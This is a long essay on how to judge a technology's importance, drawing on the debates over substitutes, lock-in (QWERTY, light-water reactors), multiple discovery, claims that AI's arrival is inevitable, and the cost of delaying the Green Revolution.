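The historian David Edgerton thought Fogel's reasoning about railroads also applied to cars, electricity and civil aviation, and that most histories of technology went wrong by ignoring it. When he wrote *The Shock of the Old*, nobody had estimated the loss from going without these technologies in as much detail as Fogel had for railroads.

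Histories usually date a technology by its invention or first use, so they place flight in 1903, nuclear power in 1945 and the internet in 1965. The heaviest use comes decades later. Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s, and the use of electricity and cars was still growing every year a century after they were introduced. Dating a technology by its invention therefore leads people to look for its effects too early.

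Historians also tend to follow the few inventions that later became important. Most inventions are never used, and many that reach the market fail, so these histories tend to leave out the rivals that nearly every technology had. In the early 1900s gasoline cars were briefly less common in the United States than steam or electric cars, and about a fifth of Berlin's motor taxis were electric between 1907 and 1918. People can miss an alternative even while others are installing it. In the mid-1980s Edgerton asked engineering students what could replace satellites for long-distance communication. They couldn't think of anything, although companies were then laying fiber-optic cables around the world.

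Edgerton concludes, as Fogel did, that a technology's importance is its advantage over the next-best way of doing the same job, and that wide use doesn't prove a technology is important. Offices use many paper clips, for example, but could manage with staples and folders.

This argument depends mostly on the claim about alternatives, which is weaker than it sounds because it implies only that a substitute probably existed, not how good it was. Judging that still requires comparing each technology with its alternatives.

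### Horses, rockets, condoms and airplanes

Germany spent about $500 million on the V-2 rocket. Each rocket could carry a ton of explosive 200 miles and could be used only once, whereas a bomber could carry ten times as much over a longer distance and fly repeatedly. The Germans made nearly 6,000 V-2s, which killed about 5,000 people, while at least 10,000 slave laborers died producing them. All the V-2s together had less destructive power than a single large Allied air raid on a city. By one estimate, Germany could have built 24,000 fighter aircraft instead.

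Edgerton says that the horse contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V-2 did. Armies on both sides still relied on animals, and Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, notes that one American division used more than 10,000 horses and mules in the Italian campaign. But the V-2 is a weak comparison, because it first saw combat in late 1944, when Germany was no longer conquering territory.

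Edgerton also asks whether the condom has been more significant than the airplane, though he admits this may be impossible to assess. Bombers, at least, achieved less than their commanders claimed. American investigators found after the war that bombing German cities had a negligible effect on production, while attacks on transport and synthetic oil did real harm. They thought the blockade of Japan would have halved its war production by 1945 without any bombing. Either the bombing or the blockade could have done much of the damage to the Japanese economy alone, so neither was necessary for that part of it.

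American factories were making 1.4 million condoms a day in 1931, and annual British sales rose from about 43 million in 1949 to 150 million in the late 1960s. Edgerton uses this history mainly to argue that the contraceptive pill was not the only technology that could have made the sexual revolution possible. These figures are poor evidence of the condom's importance, because they measure only use, which by his own rule does not establish importance. To rank the condom against the airplane, one would need to know how many pregnancies and infections people would have avoided by other means without condoms.

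### Whether this hides real breaks

Almost any new technology can look minor when compared with its predecessor, especially early on. The United States spent about $2 billion to make four atomic bombs during the Second World War, or $500 million for each city they could destroy. American investigators calculated that 220 ordinary bombers could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. By that comparison, the atomic bomb was a very poor use of money, but within two decades rockets were carrying hydrogen bombs that no fleet of ordinary bombers could match.

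Edgerton concedes this. He puts the hydrogen bomb in a different class and says his wartime cases show that judging a technology only by its early stages is short-sighted. He also grants that electronics has hardly any substitute and that some uses of computers may have none. Like other defenders of counterfactuals, he replies that people who call a technology revolutionary already rely on a counterfactual, usually a world in which nobody did the job at all. A fairer comparison will sometimes still show a large difference.

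A review in American Scientist (2007) also objected that he says little about incentives and markets, which largely determine which ideas spread. This matters for his argument because a rival technology of 1900 is only a good substitute for a technology of 1950 if somebody would have paid to improve it in the meantime. *Rocket science no match for a washing appliance* (Times Higher Education, 2007) suggests that cars and electric grids helped states and large companies accumulate power, an effect that a comparison of costs would leave out.

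### Losing electricity and never having had it

Edgerton describes a newspaper writer who imagined the world without computers, found that it would barely work, and inferred that computers were extraordinarily important. The writer had really imagined every computer suddenly breaking down. Before electronic computers, offices processed data on punched-card machines, and teams of people did long calculations with mechanical or electric calculators. If nobody had built an electronic computer, people would have kept using and improving these methods.

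If a large city lost its electricity for good tomorrow, people would start dying within days. Water pumps would stop, food and medicines would spoil, and hospitals would lose their ventilators once the backup generators ran out of fuel. A city that had never had electricity would have few buildings too tall to climb, and it would get its water by gravity or steam pump. Its people would be poorer and would probably die younger, since gas and steam can't do everything that electricity does. But they would not face a sudden collapse, because nobody would have built the city around electricity.

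Dependence also grows after adoption because people stop maintaining the alternatives. Households with electric light used to keep paraffin lamps and candles, and ships carried hand-powered steering gear. As the main systems became more reliable, people in rich countries gave up many of these backups.

Suppose again that a technology gives people 40 units of welfare a year and the best substitute gives them 30. A country that never adopts the technology loses 10 units a year. Another country adopts it, lets the substitute decay, and then bans the technology. Its welfare might fall to 5 and climb steadily back to 30 over ten years. It would then lose 225 units over the decade, compared with 100 for the country that never adopted the technology. The extra 125 units result from withdrawing the technology after people came to depend on it, so counting all 225 as the technology's value would more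 than double the correct figure of 100.

The cost of replacing a technology can also understate how much a society gained by adopting it. A country that grew rich by burning coal can replace its coal plants with something cleaner for perhaps a few percent of its income. It could have lost more than that if it had never burned coal, because the wealth and engineering skill that make the replacement cheap came partly from coal.

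### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Lock-in* occurs when past adoption makes switching to an alternative difficult or expensive, even if the alternative was once as good. It usually develops through several processes at once. Makers and users learn from experience, so the next version works better. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had their designs flying. People also benefit from using what others use. A railway is more useful if its *gauge*, the distance between its rails, matches that of the lines it connects to.

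The need for compatible equipment then keeps the choice in place. Railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at the same time, so new track or wheels must fit the old equipment still in use. A gauge can therefore outlast all the equipment originally built for it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the world's most common gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches, to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle.

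Economists say that a technology has *increasing returns* to adoption when each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Some technologies become less attractive as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites.

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how chance can settle a competition between two technologies with increasing returns. Puffert gives a version with simple numbers. For half of all buyers, technology A is worth 10 at the start and B is worth 8. For the other half, the values are reversed. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. Buyers arrive in random order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

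At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead moves up and down like the running count of heads minus tails in a series of fair coin tosses. But if A gets 21 adoptions ahead, its extra users add 2.1 points to its relative value, which outweighs the 2 points by which B's natural supporters prefer B. From then on everybody chooses A. If B gets 21 ahead first, everybody chooses B instead. It takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average for one of them to get that far ahead.

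Neither technology is better overall in that version. In another version all buyers have the same tastes, and B starts worse but improves faster.

| Previous adoptions of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next buyer | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next buyer | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer would get a value of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so they choose A. Their choice raises A's value for later buyers and leaves B's at 4, so every later buyer also chooses A. After 90 adoptions, buyers get 19 from A, but they would have gotten 31 from B if the earlier buyers had chosen it.

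In the same example, the cost of changing course grows as more people buy A. Suppose a government pays each buyer just enough to choose B, and stops once B can compete unaided. If it begins before anyone has bought A, the gap it must cover is 6 for the first buyer and closes after 20 buyers, for a total cost of 63. If it waits until 90 people have bought A, the gap starts at 15 and closes after 50 buyers, for a total cost of about 383, or six times as much.

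Arthur assumes that nobody owns either technology and that buyers don't look ahead. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that an owner of B who expected it to improve could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. Puffert accepts the logic but points out that somebody has to know in advance that B will improve faster, and people often don't know this about a new technology.

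### The typewriter keyboard

Economists have argued most about QWERTY, the standard English keyboard, named after its first six letters. Paul David made it the leading example of lock-in in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He wrote that the printer Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard because the metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon sold typewriters without those arms, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words.

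David thinks QWERTY won because touch typing appeared in the late 1880s and teachers taught it on that layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout they would find in offices. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists could not easily relearn, so the makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too. David considered QWERTY the wrong system and cited wartime US Navy experiments with August Dvorak's layout, patented in the 1930s, in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days.

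*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Their 1996 article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors*, describes a Navy report in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 given more QWERTY training gained 28 percent. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment himself.

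This criticism seriously weakens the ten-day figure but does much less damage to David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing teachers. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent.

More recent work disputes the idea that the layout was an accident. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY and its European variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that the layout was designed deliberately and stress its place in the makers' intellectual property strategy. If they are right, Remington had good reasons to adopt it, but that doesn't explain why people still use it on machines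 with nothing to jam. The best explanation is still that they have already learned it. So typists are probably locked in, but they lose at most about a tenth of their efficiency, and retraining them would cost more than it gained.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call *light water*, both to carry heat away and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors that used graphite. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water was inferior and became dominant because of its head start.

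The US Navy chose light water for its submarines. By the end of 1960 American yards had launched 13 nuclear ships and were building 33 more, and Westinghouse and General Electric had finished or begun eight power reactors. The government had also hurried the design into civilian use to show during the Cold War that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. The two companies then offered utilities fixed-price contracts, and American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965.

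Some of light water's advantage came from learning. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second cut it by another 4 percent. But buyers also acted on promises. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation behind it produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor that utilities ordered that year was supposed to produce 926. These buyers were largely betting on future improvements, whereas buyers in Arthur's simple model respond only to past adoptions.

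Showing that light water was inferior is harder. Cowan means that another design would have been better if it had been adopted instead, which nobody can observe. In a 1954 summary of cost studies, a type of light-water reactor had the lowest estimated cost, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. The highest estimate was 1.03 cents, and the author thought even this gap might be within the margin of uncertainty. Heavy-water reactors later had a better operating record than light-water reactors.

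Britain chose an advanced gas-cooled design in 1965, and Edgerton reports that the choice was predicted to lose about £2 billion, in 1975 prices, compared with a program of pressurized light-water reactors. Light water may always have been the better technology, or it may have become better by 1965 because the Americans had spent more than a decade developing it, as Cowan's account would predict. The British figure can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it measures the cost of choosing another design after light water had its lead.

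### Deciding early and deciding late

The clearest evidence that lock-in can be expensive comes from less famous cases. British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites estimates that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. But many of the wagons belonged to the coal mines, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Replacing them took an authority that could make everyone switch together, and it happened only after the government nationalized both industries.

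Timing made a large difference with railway gauges. North America had six widely used gauges in the 1870s and standardized quickly once traffic between regions grew. Spain still has a different gauge from France because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion.

Restraint is a deliberate decision to do without a feasible technology or to develop it more slowly. When hardly anyone uses the technology yet, the loss from restraint is the gap between the technology and its substitutes, because nobody has built hospitals or trained a workforce around it. People who argue about restraint often appeal instead to what would happen if we lost something we already have, which is the wrong comparison for such a technology. A country that closes working nuclear plants bears costs that a country without any would not. Restraint before adoption can also improve the substitutes, because they keep their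 users and investors. Fogel's extra canals, for example, made sense only in a country that had no railroads.

These are reasons to decide on a technology early, but people know least about a technology before anyone has used it. The builders of the first railways, for example, did not foresee how much traffic would one day pass between regions. A government that acts early may block something harmful with little difficulty, but it may also block something whose benefits nobody has yet seen. The ease of acting early therefore does not justify restricting a technology without some evidence of harm. A government that waits for better evidence should expect the technology to become harder to reverse as people adopt it, and should count that as a disadvantage of waiting.

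## Whether someone else would have invented it

Fogel imagined the United States without railroads and asked how people would have moved their freight. If only the engineers who built the first railroads had been missing, others would probably have built railroads soon afterward, and the loss would have been much smaller. An inventor's *replaceability* is the degree to which other people would have done what the inventor did. How much an inventor contributed therefore depends on how many years behind the nearest rival was, which is hard to estimate.

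Rival inventors were sometimes only hours apart. (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, just before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with a competing design. The lawsuit over who owned the invention lasted until 1879. Without Bell, people would probably have had the telephone at about the same time.

### The case for inevitability

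A *multiple discovery* is the same discovery or invention made independently by two or more people or groups. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 of them in 1922. Kelly (2010) reports that their cases ran from 1420 to 1901 and included five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railroad was inevitable once people had railroads and electric motors. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, their answer was that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor.

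The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961. He went further and argued that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining, and that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). A discovery can look unique just because everyone else stopped looking once it was announced. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish provides a partial test, because many of his findings were still unknown when he died and other scientists later rediscovered them.

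Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this reasoning to AI. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could have built a telescope before people could grind lenses. They argue that once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly and often comes from several people. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Judging by the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

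Barnett and his coauthors also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, street grids, currency and a concept of zero, as the Spanish did. The essay concludes that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses, and that a ban can only delay them.

People would plausibly have invented the jet engine eventually, but it is much less plausible that all inventions come in a fixed order. Even if every invention would have come eventually, the length of the delay matters a great deal, because a society that waits a hundred years for a technology loses about twenty times as much of its benefit as one that waits five.

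### How often people make the same discovery

Lists of multiple discoveries usually leave out the total number of discoveries, so they don't show how common multiple discovery is. Ogburn and Thomas found multiple inventors for about 150 inventions made between 1420 and 1901. That is about half of all comparable inventions if people made 300 in that period, but one in 2,000 if they made 300,000. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, in New Things Under the Sun, collects studies that also count the ideas that only one person had.

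In the spring of 1966, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63 percent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.

Hill and Stein found almost the same rate without relying on anyone's memory. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They normally submit each finished model to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. Researchers can therefore see afterward when two teams were independently working on the same protein. Between 1999 and 2017, this happened with 2.9 percent of proteins.

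Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that reappeared in later years, 197 (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. That figure includes cases where the same author wrote both papers, and Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is more plausible.

The rate for patents is far lower. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an *interference* to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds have data on all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02 percent. This probably understates how often people duplicate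 each other's inventions, since an inventor who hears that a rival has already filed may never apply.

All these rates describe ordinary papers and patents. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, compiled a list of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 that can be used to calculate a rate. He concluded that multiple invention was extremely common among them. So Ogburn and Thomas were probably right about famous inventions, but we can't generalize from their list to all inventions.

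### From coincidence to delay

To estimate a cost of delay, one needs to know how long it would have taken someone else to make the discovery. Clancy gets a rough answer from the rates above. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a chance *p* that someone else will publish the same idea during that year. If the original researcher gives up and *p* stays the same every year, then

chance that nobody finds the idea in *n* years = (1 − p)^n

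If someone has a chance *p* of finding the idea each year, the average wait is 1 ÷ *p* years. At 2.5 percent a year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is 0.975^20, or about 60 percent.

| Annual chance that someone else finds it | Chance that nobody does in 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 years |
| 1.25% | 78% | 80 years |
| 2.5% | 60% | 40 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |

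If a typical project takes two years, a 2.5 percent chance of rediscovery over the whole project is only about 1.25 percent a year. If the idea is worth 10 units a year more than its substitute, its discoverer can expect to have contributed 400 units when the annual chance of rediscovery is 2.5 percent, but only 100 when it is 10 percent.

An average rate of rediscovery is a poor guide to any particular idea. Suppose a tenth of ideas have a 16 percent chance of rediscovery each year and the rest have a 1 percent chance. The average is still 2.5 percent, but after 20 years only 3 percent of the first group would not have been rediscovered, compared with 82 percent of the others.

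The annual chance may also rise as people learn more about the surrounding field, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. There is little direct evidence, because people who could rediscover something usually hear about it first. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners later cited about 14 percent of them when rejecting a new application for lack of novelty. Many of those applications only partly overlapped with the older patent, so Clancy estimates that at most about 8 percent of the inventions were reinvented within a decade. He hesitates to put much weight on this figure because some of the applicants had probably copied the older patent, while other people who could have reinvented it found it in a search and gave up.

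### Why important ideas have more backups

Researchers compete most for results they expect to matter. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein's structure would receive, using information available before work on the protein began. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins whose structures more than one team had worked out received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

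This is why Clancy suggests 10 percent a year for an important idea. The number is only illustrative, but the direction is well supported. He concludes that plenty of other people could have made the central discoveries in human knowledge, but that this is not true of more minor ones. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody sees beforehand, since few people are trying to make them.

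Anesthesia seems to have been one of these. According to Mokyr, chemists first made ether in 1540. Humphry Davy suggested in 1799 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, and an anonymous note described ether's effects in 1818. Yet no surgeon operated with ether until 1842, when Crawford Long removed a diseased toe from an enslaved boy in Georgia. Horace Wells used nitrous oxide in 1844, William Morton publicized ether in 1846, and James Simpson discovered the effects of chloroform in about 1847. Mokyr thinks all this could have happened a century earlier, because even in the 1840s nobody understood how the drugs worked.

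By the 1840s the invention was likely, and several people reached the same idea within five years. But it had been possible for a very long time before that, so the fact that several people reached it at about the same time doesn't show that it was inevitable or that it came as early as it could have.

Whether inventions usually come late is a separate question from how often different people invent the same thing at about the same time. Potter used the AI model Claude to check whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not. The airplane, for instance, had to wait for an engine that was powerful for its weight. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* adds that an invention needs a market, so a delay is only puzzling once people could make the thing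 and would buy it.

Some inventions appear long after they become possible. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, writing in Asterisk, describes his chart of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and people in the Middle East were blowing glass 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Potter's survey is still good evidence that most useful inventions come soon after they become possible. But neither he nor Fortier-Dubois can include things that people could have invented and still haven't, so the survey and the chart will both tend to make invention look faster than it is.

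### How many people have to be trying

Merton was more careful about inevitability than many people who quote him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he points out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If only a few people are working on a problem, he writes, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was arguing against funding agencies that wanted to avoid duplicated research.

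Suppose ten groups are working on a problem, and each has a 1 percent chance of solving it in any year. The chance that all of them fail for 20 years is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. If eight of the groups stop, it rises to 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. So a discovery that is very likely while ten groups are competing may be unlikely if most of them agree to stop.

Merton also tried to reconcile multiple discovery with scientific genius. He argued that others would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many lesser scientists, not a single replacement, to make them all.

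### When war and politics divided science

If anyone with the right background could make a given discovery, two groups of scientists who stopped communicating should have kept finding the same things. The First World War separated Allied scientists from those of the Central Powers. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's work fell by 85 percent from prewar levels. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. This is only weak evidence about rediscovery, because titles show what people worked on rather than what they found, and each side's wartime needs may have drawn its scientists toward different subjects.

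Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built whole fields in Moscow in which Americans worked much less than one would expect. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians began to cite Soviet papers much more often.

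But Clancy notes that neither the number of mathematics papers nor the citations to them changed much after the reunion. If the rates for ordinary papers applied to everything, each side should have been missing most of what the other knew, and the reunion should have transformed mathematics. Perhaps the most important results had crossed the Iron Curtain, or perhaps both sides had found them. To find out, Clancy suggests checking how many of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had American counterparts, but doesn't know of anyone who has done this.

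### How likely the knowledge was

Mokyr accepts that multiple discoveries happen, but he thinks they show only that an invention was likely given what people already knew, and not that the knowledge itself was likely. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given",

P(invention) = P(invention | knowledge) × P(knowledge) + P(invention | no knowledge) × P(no knowledge)

Suppose the science needed for an invention had a 20 percent chance of appearing, and the invention was 95 percent likely with that science and 1 percent likely without it. The invention then had only about a 20 percent chance overall, but a historian who studied only the period after the science appeared would find many rival inventors.

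Uncertainty also builds up over a chain of discoveries. If each of ten steps is 95 percent likely given the one before, all ten together are only about 60 percent likely. Even once the knowledge exists, someone has to think of applying it, and people then have to adopt the result. Anesthesia was delayed because people were slow to think of applying what they knew, while Islamic countries rejected the printing press for centuries on religious grounds.

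The electromagnetic telegraph depended on Hans Oersted's discovery in 1819 that an electric current turns a compass needle. He needed a battery for this, which Volta had invented about twenty years earlier. Charles Wheatstone in England and Samuel Morse in America later built the first practical electromagnetic telegraphs, though not entirely independently, since the physicist Joseph Henry had advised both of them. Mokyr thinks that without Oersted's discovery, inventors might have perfected a telegraph that used the chemical effects of electricity. Without batteries, they would have had to improve the French semaphore system, which at its peak had 530 relay stations and covered 5,000 miles. Luck can therefore affect which technology people invent, even if they would have found some way to send messages quickly anyway.

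Mokyr's main test case is China, which built up a large body of knowledge separately from Europe. Chinese scholars knew by the ninth century that a compass needle does not point exactly north, yet they never connected magnetism with electricity. Mokyr thinks that without the West, China might have come up with smallpox vaccination, hot-air balloons or aspirin, which require little theory, but he doesn't think anyone would have invented the internal combustion engine or the microprocessor.

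China is a single case, and its separate development ended when European science arrived, so nobody can say what Chinese scientists would have found in another 500 years. Mokyr's argument also matters less for decisions today than for understanding the past. Scientists in many countries now share the same physics and computer science, so for a technology that needs only existing knowledge, P(knowledge) is already 1. Whether anyone invents it then depends on how likely people are to use that knowledge, which depends on how many try.

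### Replies to the Mechanize essay

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil point by point. They list the wheel among the inventions that different civilizations made independently. But people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and never used them for transport, although the Maya built a raised, paved road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draft animals. Drago replies that they could still have used wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He also mentions an astronomical calculating machine that the Greeks built in the second century BC, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD.

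The evidence from the Aztecs and the Spanish has the same weakness as the lists of multiple discoveries, because Barnett and his coauthors count what the two societies had in common but not how they differed. The Aztecs had no wheeled transport, and one could answer that it would have reached Mexico eventually, but Drago objects that a prediction with no time limit can't be proved wrong. The essay says that the technologies societies have held back had good substitutes or offered no quick advantage, and Drago makes a similar complaint about this explanation.

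Drago also disputes that the order of inventions is fixed. Tools for defending computers, for example, don't have to come after tools for attacking them. He thinks AI arrived early because Google published the design behind today's language models and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit. He credits decisions like these with bringing general AI decades closer, though that figure is a guess. If he is even partly right, the timing of AI was not fixed, but the choices he lists all sped AI up, so they don't show that people could stop it.

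The Mechanize essay's argument is strongest for technologies whose value many people can see in advance and whose prerequisites already exist. Advanced AI meets both conditions, so if one group didn't build it, many others should be able to. But the essay treats the competition among these groups as permanent. Rival companies and countries have good reason to build whatever gives them an advantage, but they could become better at making agreements and checking that others keep them. If such agreements reduced the number of groups pursuing a technology, its invention would become less certain, as in the example of the ten groups.

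### Inevitable or indispensable

A technology can be inevitable even if society could do without it. By 1880, when Edison and Swan both patented incandescent lamps, somebody was almost certain to produce a practical one. But a city in 1900 could have lit its streets and homes with gas and kerosene instead.

A technology can also be indispensable but not inevitable. Surgeons had nothing else that worked nearly as well as anesthesia, and patients suffered terribly without it. But ether was available for three centuries before anyone used it in surgery, and surgeons could easily have overlooked it for longer.

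Evidence that other people were close to the same invention affects only our estimate of how long the world would have waited for it, not of how much people would have lost each year they waited. If one company holds back while its rivals continue, the world waits only until a rival catches up, but if everyone holds back, the loss continues for as long as they do.

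## Food, medicine and the cost of delay

City dwellers in 1900 could have managed with gas light, and Americans in 1890 could have moved much of their freight by canal. It is harder to doubt that progress in food and medicine depends on particular technologies, because the substitutes were often poor and people died for lack of anything better. For one of these technologies, improved crop varieties, economists have estimated the losses from a delay as well as the losses if nobody had ever bred them.

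### The Green Revolution

In the mid-1960s, plant breeders at international research centers began releasing *high-yielding varieties* of wheat, rice and maize to farmers in poor countries. The rise in harvests that followed became known as the Green Revolution. Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall and tend to fall over when heavily fertilized. The new varieties put less of their energy into stalks and leaves, and they were shorter and stiffer, so they could carry more grain.

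*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates how these varieties affected 90 developing countries. It relies on the year each crop's first high-yielding variety came out, rather than on how quickly each country planted the new seeds, because a well-run country might have planted them early and also grown faster for other reasons. The first such varieties came out in 1965 for wheat, 1966 for rice and maize, 1974 for cowpeas, 1983 for sorghum and 1984 for cassava. The research centers made their seeds available to every country, so these dates did not depend on how any one country was doing. Wheat, rice and maize came first largely because scientists in rich countries had already worked on them for decades.

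The analysis first compared different crops in the same country and year. A drought or a new supply of tractors affects all of a country's crops, so if wheat yields rise faster than buckwheat yields after 1965, the new wheat varieties are the likely reason. Before the new varieties were released, yields of the crops that would receive them followed the same trend as those of other crops. Ten years after release, their yields were 9 percent higher relative to the others, and after 40 years they were 75 percent higher.

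In the second step, Gollin and colleagues worked out how much each country stood to gain, given what its farmers were already growing in 1961–64:

predicted gain = sum over all crops of (crop's share of output before 1965 × crop's gain from new varieties)

If new varieties raise wheat yields by 80 percent and sorghum yields by 10 percent, a country that grew three-quarters wheat and one-quarter sorghum has a predicted gain of 62.5 percent, and a country with the opposite mix has one of 27.5 percent. If the two countries' incomes had been growing at the same rate and the first country's then grows faster, the new varieties probably contributed. In an earlier draft, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2018) used local soil and climate instead of the crop mix. They found that planting high-yielding varieties on another 10 percent of a country's cropland raised its GDP per head by about 15 percent.

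The 2021 version estimates that the new varieties had raised food crop yields in the average country by 44 percent by 2010, not counting further gains from farmers switching to the improved crops. If the whole Green Revolution had come ten years later, GDP per head in the developing world would have been 17 percent, or $1,273, lower in 2010. The total loss over 45 years would have been $83 trillion, about one year of world output.

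These losses are far larger than the value of the missing grain. Higher yields allowed people to leave farming for more productive work. They also led families to have fewer children, which left a larger share of the population at working age and accounts for about a fifth of the effect on income.

The 44 percent estimate is more reliable than the 17 percent estimate. Many of the countries that grew mostly rice and wheat are in Asia, and some of them, such as South Korea, grew rich partly by exporting manufactured goods. Gollin and colleagues found no significant difference in growth before 1965 between the countries that benefited early and the rest. The gap opened about ten years later, as one would expect if the seeds caused it. But this test can't rule out some other advantage that these countries gained after 1965. The estimate also omits environmental damage and any effects through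 world food prices.

### Why delay is the better question

Gollin and colleagues also estimated that without any Green Revolution, GDP per head in 2010 would have been 51 percent lower, but they think this almost certainly overstates the loss. Every country in their sample had benefited to some degree by 2010, so they had to extrapolate beyond their data. They also had to assume that nobody would have found another source of growth in 45 years.

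A ten-year delay is much closer to what is in the data, where cassava farmers waited 19 years longer than wheat farmers for a high-yielding variety. It is also a more believable baseline, since companies or national laboratories would probably have bred similar crops eventually.

We can only guess how long that would have taken. Around 1960, India's national rice program was making no more than a few dozen crosses between varieties a year, while the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 in its early years. Private companies had little reason to fill the gap, because farmers could save the seeds and share them with neighbors. Gollin and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a delay of at least a decade, and that it could have been substantially longer. They also calculated the loss from a 25-year delay, which is much larger than the loss from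 a 10-year delay.

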